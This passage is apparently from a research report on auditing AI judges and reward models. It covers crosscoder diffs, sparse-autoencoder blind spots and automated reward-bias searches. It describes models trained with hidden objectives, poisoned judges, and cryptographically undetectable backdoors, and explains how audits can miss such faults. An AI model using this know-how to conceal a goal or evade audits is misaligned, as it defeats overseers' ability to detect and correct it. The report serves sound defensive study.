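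They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't directly penalize the lengths, and it discourages splitting because two features would take up two of the limited places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed the scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder marked fewer, and most of those passed.

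A causal test supported the correction. The researchers added selected features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's. They selected the same number of features from each crosscoder, choosing those with the highest relative norms. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of these features with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the features that closed the most of the gap.

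Some of the genuine chat features would interest an auditor of judges, such as those for false information in a user's message and for the response length a user wants. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the special tokens that separate a user's message from the reply. If judge training works similarly, many of its changes may appear at the tokens just before the verdict.

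### Looking for small changes

Even a corrected crosscoder can miss a small change. It can use only a limited number of features on each text, and features that both models use constantly reduce the reconstruction error the most, so it would probably leave out a slight preference for one company.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the training loss:

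L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_start) − (W_ft − W_start) · z‖²

Here h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activations, z holds the activations of features outside a reserved shared group, and each matrix W holds those features' directions in one of the two models. The term rewards the crosscoder for reproducing the difference between the models, however small. Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer ordinary prompts and then run both models on all the answers, since the difference should be clearest on text that only one of the models would write.

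They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models with false beliefs about baking, models that gave risky financial advice and a model that had to hide the word "gold". The method found a relevant feature in all ten. A rival crosscoder that also reserves shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper is inconsistent about one of them). The paper calls the failures false positives, but an auditor would count them as misses.

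To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both, every feature outside the shared group fell between 0.492 and 0.506. Identical copies are an easy test because even a judge trained on sound data would differ from its starting model in many harmless ways. An auditor would need to know how often one of those differences looks like a fault.

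An auditor may not have the starting model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using a crosscoder in which some features can contribute to only one of the models. In Qwen, they found a feature that controlled whether the model repeated the Chinese government's positions. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, they found one that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism, so finding it is good evidence that a diff can reveal something nobody was looking for.

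But most of the model-specific features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between crosscoder training runs with the same settings. A feature in Llama for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three runs. If each run had an independent two-thirds chance of finding it, one run would miss it a third of the time, while three runs would all miss it about 4% of the time. An auditor should therefore train more than one crosscoder before reporting that they found no concerning differences.

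This method might help explain why two judges from different developers disagree on particular answers. It may be less useful for comparing a judge with the model it was fine-tuned from, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features when they tried it on such pairs.

### Comparing output probabilities

*Diff Mining* doesn't use activations. Before a language model produces probabilities for the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The method measures how much fine-tuning raised the logit ℓ of each token v after a text x:

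Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v^ft(x) − ℓ_v^start(x)

With the recommended settings, an auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. A model fine-tuned on baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit than the original model does, even in an article about football.

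The researchers applied this to the Llama model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models. The token "AI" appeared on about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) on 15% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 supposed errors.

The researchers already had the list of errors when they made these matches. They matched "iron", "calcium" and "copper" to a supposed preference for answers that give atomic numbers, but an auditor without the list might conclude only that the training data mentioned chemistry. The results also depended on the choice of texts. Multilingual text revealed colour words, which matched an error about answers in Spanish, and maths problems revealed "odds", which matched one about how to express probabilities.

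An auditor could use this method on a judge that writes its verdict if both models use the same tokens and the auditor can read all their logits. It would not work on a reward model that outputs only a number, because that model produces no token logits. A crosscoder could still compare the reward model's activations with those of its starting model.

### Whether success on narrow models carries over to judges

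Most of these test models were fine-tuned on data about a single subject, which may have made their differences from the original models unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method that succeeded. The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts.

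One model in the study had acquired a love of cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model's response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". Across the study's model organisms, an AI agent with this kind of evidence was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

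Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same kinds of model. A language model that saw only the crosscoder's output identified the training aim about as well as the agent did with the average difference, except on the cat model, where it did worse. Since a simple average already reveals what these models learned, a crosscoder's success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on a subtler change.

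The researchers who studied the average difference suspect it reflects overfitting to a theme that every training example shares. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned its intended behaviour less well. *Diff Mining* was more robust to this mixing. On a model that had learned false facts about baking, it found more relevant tokens than the average difference did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part baking text.

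Ordinary judge training is likely to be more varied than this. Preference data covers many subjects, and all the examples have in common is that someone preferred one answer to another. A diff might therefore reveal mainly that the model had learned to grade. If 1% of the examples unfairly favoured one company, the skewed data would be diluted 99 to one, far more than in the two-to-one mixture. The company's name or style might still leave a trace, but these experiments can't show how strong it would be.

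Minder and colleagues' results on chat training are more relevant because that training was broad. They found many interpretable features, but far too many to examine carefully by hand. A diff also doesn't show which changes are faults, since a new feature for arithmetic mistakes may be exactly what the developer wanted from a judge.

Nobody seems to have published a diff of a judge or reward model against its starting model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* comes close because it compares models trained on preference data, which reward models also learn from, but those models write answers rather than grade them. A good first test would be to diff one of the judges that Tong and colleagues poisoned and a clean judge against the same starting model, and see whether an auditor could identify the corrupted one.

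### What comparing outputs can already reveal

Auditors should also check whether comparing the two models' internals reveals anything that comparing their outputs doesn't. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

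The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one described differences in more general terms. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other method found that the newer one used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

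This did not test crosscoders, because neither method read the compared models' own activations, but it does suggest an inexpensive first step for auditing a judge. The auditor can have the starting model and the judge grade the same 1,000 pairs, then ask a language model to describe the pairs on which their verdicts differ. If the judge has become more generous to long or flattering answers, this may be enough to show it.

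Both methods failed on a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. They detected only that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a side effect of its training. The assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts, but Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. A judge's hidden objective might also leave no sign in ordinary verdicts, so a white-box diff, which compares the two models' internals, would be most valuable in a case like this.

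### Old features put to new use

A diff can also miss a fault that judge training introduced by giving an existing feature a new role. Suppose a middle layer of the starting model represents an answer's quality and how much the answer flatters the grader. Answer A scores 2 for quality and 0 for flattery, and answer B scores 1 for quality and 2 for flattery. When the starting model acts as a judge, its later layers use only quality, so A wins by 2 to 1.

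Now suppose judge training leaves the middle layer unchanged but changes the later layers so that they add 0.8 times the flattery to the score. A still gets 2, but B gets 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.6 and wins. In a crosscoder trained on the middle layer, each feature would have the same strength and direction in both models, so the comparison would show no difference even though the judge now rewards flattery.

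Changes of this kind may be common. Minder and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. Kassem and colleagues took a feature from a fine-tuned model that gave harmful advice and added its direction to the starting model's activations. The starting model then gave harmful advice too, which they interpret as a sign that fine-tuning had activated an existing capability.

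Even a crosscoder trained on the right layer can't reliably tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts, which Minder and colleagues describe as an open problem. This happens because the shared code gives each feature a single activation on each text for both models. If the starting model's flattery feature responds only to compliments about a person's appearance, and judge training extends it to compliments about a person's grading, the crosscoder can't represent the feature's different patterns of activity in the two models.

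An auditor who suspected flattery could test for a new role directly by adding the flattery direction to both models while each grades the same pairs. If only the judge's verdicts changed, judge training had probably connected flattery to the verdict. This test can't find faults the auditor doesn't already suspect. A crosscoder trained on later layers might find the change without that suspicion, because the extra 0.8 would have altered the activations by those layers.

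### Faults the starting model already had

A diff also misses any fault that the judge inherited. If the starting model already preferred long answers and judge training did not change this, even a perfect diff would not show the preference, because both models would share it. Zheng and colleagues found very strong length bias in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were general chat models, so a judge fine-tuned from a model like those could have the bias from the start. A judge could also inherit a hidden objective, such as secretly favouring the products of the starting model's developer.

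Suppose there is a 10% chance that the starting model has a serious fault that carries over to the judge, and an independent 5% chance that judge training adds one. The judge then has a 14.5% chance of having at least one fault (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). A clean result from a diff that never misses a new fault would lower this only to 10%. If the diff missed half of the new faults, a clean result would lower it only to about 12.3%. Getting below 10% would require auditing the starting model as well.

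## What sparse decompositions leave out

Auditing the starting model is a bigger job than auditing a change to it, because the auditor needs an account of everything the model represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes closest to providing this by producing a list of features that a person can read. Enumerative safety is the hope that if nothing on a judge's list is alarming, nothing inside the judge is either. How reasonable this is depends on what the list leaves out.

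### Features, bias and residual

For a text x, an SAE splits the activations h(x) at one layer and one token into three parts:

h(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j + b + r(x)

The sum over features and the bias b have the same form as in a crosscoder, and usually a few dozen to a few hundred features are active at once. The residual r(x) is whatever remains, and its size is the reconstruction error. If our judge prefers the company that wrote answer B, the preference could be in the features or in the residual, but an auditor normally reads only the features.

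Researchers measure the residual in two ways. One is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the fraction explained that researchers report for natural language autoencoders:

FVU = E‖r(x)‖² / E‖h(x) − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is again the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction.

The other measure is how much worse the model predicts text when a researcher replaces its activations with the reconstruction and lets the later layers continue as usual. Prediction loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert the loss into a score:

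share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_zero is the loss after setting all the activations to zero. This damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. For example, if the loss is 2 for the intact model, 12 with the activations zeroed and 2.18 with the reconstruction, the score is 98.2%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports a score of 98.2% for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. An auditor who reported only the 98.2% would be giving an accurate figure that is very misleading by itself.

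For a judge, counting how many verdicts change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations would be more informative. If the judge picks B with its own activations and A with the reconstruction, something in the residual helped produce the verdict for B. The auditor would also have to check that other errors of the same size don't change the verdict as easily.

### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

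If an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the residual could contain a hundred directions that each account for 0.1%. They could all be noise, but one could encode a goal, and 0.1% of the variance may be enough for that.

A direction can have low variance because it is rarely active. If the total variance is 100, activations typically lie about 10 from their average. Suppose the activation along one direction is 10 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is then about 0.1, or 0.1% of the total, but on that one text it is about as large as the typical distance of a whole activation from the average.

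Later layers can also amplify a weak direction. If the activation along a direction is equally likely to be −0.3 or 0.3, its variance is 0.09. If the layers that form the verdict multiply that activation by 10, it can shift the log-odds of the verdict by 3, enough to turn a 70% probability for A into about 10%.

SAE training minimises squared error, so it favours features that are common and strong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on artificial data. The researchers built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity.

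In a test with known features, all four sparse decomposition designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others still recovered almost none, so the design matters a lot. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how densely they are packed, so these percentages may not apply to judges. But this training would tend to miss rare features, such as a hidden objective that seldom comes into play.

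High-variance parts of a model's activations don't necessarily matter much to its output. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) studied SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs have large squared errors but change the predictions little, so much of what they leave out must matter little to the output. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes a case in which the variance explained looked better with scale while the reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log is a weak source, but its recommendation to judge SAEs mainly by their effect on the model's behaviour fits the other evidence.

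### What researchers have found in the residual

The early work on residuals dates from 2024 and used older models. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, replaced GPT-2's activations either with an SAE's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Reconstructions tend to be slightly too short, but changing only the activations' length had almost no effect, so the problem was the reconstructions' direction.

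Gurnee suggested that random errors might be an unfair comparison. If half of a model's dimensions don't affect its output, about half of a random error has no effect, while an SAE's error may fall mostly where the model is sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim tested this by shifting activations along more realistic directions, each the difference between two activations. Most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied between layers.

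This is only partly good news for an auditor, because it suggests that SAE errors aren't unusually harmful for their size, but also that the residual lies largely in directions the model responds to. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features. GPT-2 responded to them differently than to real activations, and the paper concludes that real ones are not just "bags of SAE latents" (latents is another word for features).

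Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added features to the dictionary, but their formula for this trend fitted much better when it included a minimum error that no number of features would remove. They speculated that some of the activation might be unstructured noise or have a different kind of structure.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to try to predict this leftover part, the residual, from the original activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. This should fail if the residual is random noise, but the formula explained 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

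At a fixed sparsity in the middle layers, the part that the formula could not predict stayed about the same size however many features the SAE had. It also affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues doubt that this part consists of ordinary features that a larger SAE would capture. If they are right, an auditor could train larger and larger SAEs without ever finding it.

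"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports that large sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Running two SAEs of different sizes on a judge is therefore closer to repeating one audit than to performing two independent ones. Checking the size of the error at the token just before the verdict may be more useful, since an unusually large error there would indicate that the feature list is least complete where it matters most.

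### Do the features beat simpler methods?

Even an incomplete dictionary would be useful if its features matched the concepts the model uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. They expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, where a probe trained on thousands of raw activation values might learn the wrong pattern.

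For a fair comparison, the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then added SAE probes to the available methods. Under normal conditions, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy on new data would have fallen slightly. SAE probes brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, ordinary probes did better.

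*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. A paper that compares an SAE only with a weak method may therefore overstate the SAE's advantage.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unseen jailbreaks.

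They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which shows directly how much relevant information the residual contains. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the new jailbreaks. An auditor who had checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would have thought that it lost almost no relevant information.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had been trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap between single features and the linear probe. An SAE for a judge should probably be trained on text from the judge's own grading, because few web pages resemble a grading prompt.

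The team then deprioritized SAE research, citing these results and negative results from other groups, though they did not call SAEs useless. Neither study directly tested the search for unknown faults, which is an auditor's main reason to use an SAE. But if an SAE's dictionary has no clean feature for harmful intent, which ordinary probes detect easily, there is little reason to assume it has one for a hidden objective.

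### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests of SAE quality can distinguish a dictionary that has learned a model's concepts from one that mostly hasn't. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with certain parts fixed at random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values.

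The second, restricted version did almost as well as a normal SAE. In one design, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal SAE. For another design, one language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate that feature. The predictions were 88% accurate for the restricted SAE and 90% for the normal one, while guessing would be 50% accurate. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city, the restricted SAE matched or beat the normal one.

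But the directions in that version were only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training had room to improve the features considerably. Normal SAEs clearly learn something, since they scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the editing test, while SAEs with fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and explained only 58% of the variance.

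In one comparison, fully random directions matched a normal sparse autoencoder at recognising concepts, such as the sentiment of a text, from the best single feature (both scored 0.70). With tens of thousands of features available, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. An auditor who finds a feature that tracks flattery in a judge should therefore check how well the best feature in a random dictionary tracks flattery.

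Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They did not try the method on crosscoders, though it would be easy to adapt. Their results mean that a list full of readable features gives an auditor weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Four ways a missing feature misleads

Our judge might favour a company even if an auditor reads through its active features and finds none for that preference. The auditor could miss it for any of four reasons.

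The preference may lie in the residual. An auditor with examples of the preference can train one probe on the activations and another on the reconstruction, as the DeepMind team did, and see whether the second does worse. Without examples, the auditor can at least save the residuals and look for unusual patterns in them.

The SAE may have split the preference between features or merged it with something else. In a simple example of why training can encourage this, each answer is represented by two numbers, the first for flattery and the second for the company's name, and the company's answers always flatter the grader. An ordinary flattering answer is then (1, 0), and one of the company's answers is (1, 1).

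The natural dictionary has a flattery feature (1, 0) and a company feature (0, 1), and it uses both to reconstruct the company's answers. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (1, 1) uses only one feature for each answer. Both dictionaries reconstruct the answers exactly, but the second is sparser, so training selects it. Its flattery feature is inactive on the company's answers, and the auditor may conclude that those answers don't flatter.

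Researchers call this feature absorption. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has reduced absorption substantially, but that design was also one of three that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Splitting can be just as misleading. In the hidden-objective game, an SAE had features for the model's odd habits but none for its hidden objective.

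A feature may also exist but have the wrong label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responds to every "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the feature was active and hardly penalised them for covering too much. If a judge had a feature for praise of one company, a label such as "positive product reviews" could pass a similar test and look harmless. The auditor can catch this by writing reviews that praise other companies and checking whether the feature stays inactive.

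A feature may have the right label but never become active during the audit. This probably happened in AuditBench, where the SAE tool was run only on general prompts. Some rare features may not reach the auditor's list at all. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens, and about 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead. Most of these are probably useless, but a feature for a trigger that occurs once in 20 million tokens has about a 61% chance of being counted as dead. An auditor who deletes dead features to save time could therefore delete the feature for that trigger.

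### What SAEs can find anyway

SAEs can still reveal faults that nobody was looking for. When the DeepMind team inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

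Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar problems in existing datasets, but showed that they could also find them without an SAE, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. The advantage of SAEs here may be mostly convenience, which can matter to an auditor with a deadline. In AuditBench, an SAE did help the agent discover one model's scepticism about AI regulation.

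Finding signs of a hidden objective is much easier than certifying that a judge has none. If an SAE's dictionary contained only 8% of a judge's features, and a hidden objective had left traces in 30 of them, the chance that at least one trace was in the dictionary would be about 92% (1 − 0.92^30), but the chance that all 30 were there would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that the SAE misses features independently, which is optimistic, because the traces of a rare objective would probably all be rare. Still, it shows how an SAE can be a good source of leads even though finding nothing with it is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

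An auditor can also use an SAE without having one for the judge. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a public model with a ready-made SAE can be used to examine another model's training data. A developer could run the judge's preference data through the public model and look for features that are more active on the chosen answers than on the rejected ones. If one of those features responded to a company's name, the developer could investigate before training the judge.

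### What theory says about certification

Better engineering may fix some of these problems, but there are also mathematical limits. Korznikov and colleagues note that recovering a sparse dictionary is computationally hard in general, and that under weak assumptions the data do not determine a unique answer. The flattery example is a small case of the second problem, since two different dictionaries rebuilt the same activations perfectly.

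In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe how a dishonest contractor hired to train a model could deliberately hide a fault in it. The contractor can add a check for a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. A judge altered this way would grade normally, except that any answer carrying a valid signature would win. To find such an answer by testing inputs, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is impossible in any reasonable amount of time.

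This first construction works for any model but hides the backdoor only from black-box testing. An auditor with the weights might notice the components that check signatures. For certain simple models, such as those built on random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result mentioned earlier. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from those of an untampered model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts think. Training an SAE and reading its features would count as an efficient test.

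The stronger proof assumes an attacker who knows cryptography and controls the training, and it does not extend to modern language models. It therefore rules out a method that certifies every possible model, but leaves open whether auditors can find the faults that ordinary training produces.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a more modest defence, in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, rather than certify the model in advance. In the paper's game, an attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger and changes a function's output there while leaving it the same on nearly all other inputs. The defender then sees a function and one input, and has to say whether the input is a trigger.

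A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs relative to the complexity of the functions involved. If functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can still succeed with realistic computing power. The defender trains a fresh copy on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then checks whether the two models agree on the input in question. The copy's training data almost certainly doesn't include the trigger, so the copy will probably give the normal answer, and the disagreement exposes the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues' reference model relies on a similar idea.

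However, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence works in general when the function can be any program of reasonable size. Their proof assumes that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out what is inside them. It is unclear which of these cases a large language model is closer to.

The defence also depends on the trigger being random. A real attacker could choose an unusual input on which the fresh copy would be wrong anyway, so a disagreement there would prove nothing. Like Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the defence fails on faults without a narrow trigger, because the copy learns them too.

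## Audits of reward models and the case that narrow scorers are easier to audit

Cryptographers can hide a fault in an arbitrary program, but a judge has a much narrower job. A reward model's job is narrower still, so some of the difficulties of auditing a chat assistant may not apply to it.

### Why a single score might help an auditor

A typical reward model takes input in a fixed format and processes it once. It uses no tools and writes no text that could influence its later steps. It also gives essentially the same score every time for the same input, so an auditor doesn't have to sample many replies to find out how it behaves.

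The route from activations to score is short too. In the usual design, the model multiplies each of its final activations h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The gap between two answers' scores is then w · (h_B − h_A), which an auditor can divide into parts. On the shirt question, answer A scored 1.3 and answer B scored 2.1, a gap of 0.8. Suppose the auditor splits the difference in activations into directions for correctness, length and friendliness, and these contribute −0.6, +0.9 and +0.5, which add up to the gap. The auditor can then see that length and friendliness outweighed the mistake.

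This breakdown is exact, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers produced the activation for length, or whether that direction represents length. An auditor who stops there could blame the wrong part of the model, as Mukherjee and Sitaram found with a similar shortcut.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Because a reward model gives each answer a single score, auditors can also rank every possible one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

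The search is complete only for one-token answers to a given prompt. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. This algorithm can find bad answers but can't show that there are no worse ones.

The rankings showed differences that a benchmark score would not. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one based on Llama to "Freedom". All ten models tended to score common words higher when the prompt asked for the "best" thing ever. Much of this was because positive words are more common. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in only two models, but in eight when the prompt asked for the "worst" thing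 ever.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings from a website where visitors choose between pairs. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors and 6,591st on average among the models. The size of this difference is uncertain because the visitors were not a representative sample. However, in the search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt, which suggests that the reward model penalises mentioning the group, whatever the answer means. The researchers think training against harmful content may have caused this.

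The search for longer answers needed white-box access because it used gradients to choose its swaps. Gradients estimate, from the model's internals, how each change would affect the score. The other findings needed only the scores, so a narrow output seems to help black-box audits as well as white-box ones.

### An automated search for biases

One-word answers are far from what reward models normally score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in full-length answers without choosing the biases in advance. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, in four steps:

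1. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests attributes that might raise the score.
2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 says which one is better.
4. The search keeps the most promising attributes, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those in the same way.

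An attribute A counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but makes Claude prefer the answer less than half the time:

E[R(answer with A) − R(answer without A)] > 0, and Claude's preference rate for A < 0.5

One search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces between words, raised the score by 0.41, although Claude preferred those answers only 3% of the time. The bias appeared in many, but not all, other conversational topics.

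Another search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with unsourced quotations attributed to officials when users asked about invented events. In a broader test, adding false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, while Claude preferred the fabricated version 15.6% of the time. A model trained to maximise these scores could learn to fabricate convincing details.

The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the biases passed a strict test on new data. The method can't find a bias that Claude shares, because it defines a bias as a disagreement between Claude and the reward model. If both preferred needlessly long answers, for example, the search would miss that bias.

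To estimate how many biases the search might miss, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy added artificial rewards for three attributes: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists. They tested only the first step, in which a language model suggests attributes. The model could still suggest the right attribute when random noise was large compared with the added reward, and it did best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute.

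The plotted results use only ten trials per condition, so the recall rates are very imprecise. Even ten successes out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval extending down to about 72%. The test also used common, visible attributes. It would be much harder to suggest a preference for one company if none of the sampled answers mentioned it.

The researchers also looked for undesirable sparse autoencoder features that raised the reward. They found this less fruitful than the black-box search but consider it worth further study. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, features did help researchers identify and repair a poisoned reward model, but those researchers had examples of the fault.

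### A correction that passed its audit

Once an auditor has found a bias, a developer will want to remove it and check that it is gone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that estimate from each score. On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

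They then used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Here n was 64. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation that matters is the one within each prompt:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, corrected | GSM8K maths, original | GSM8K maths, corrected |
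|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, the correlation with length ended up larger than before for three of the four recent models, but it favoured shorter answers. On the maths problems, it ended up larger for all four and favoured longer answers. Length bias therefore returned under selection, though often in the opposite direction.

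The overall correlation between length and score can hide a length bias within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 10 and 20 words that score 5.0 and 4.0, and another has answers of 110 and 120 words that score 5.1 and 4.1. Across all four answers, the correlation is zero. But the shorter answer scores higher on both prompts, so a developer who selects the highest-scoring answer to each will always get the shorter one.

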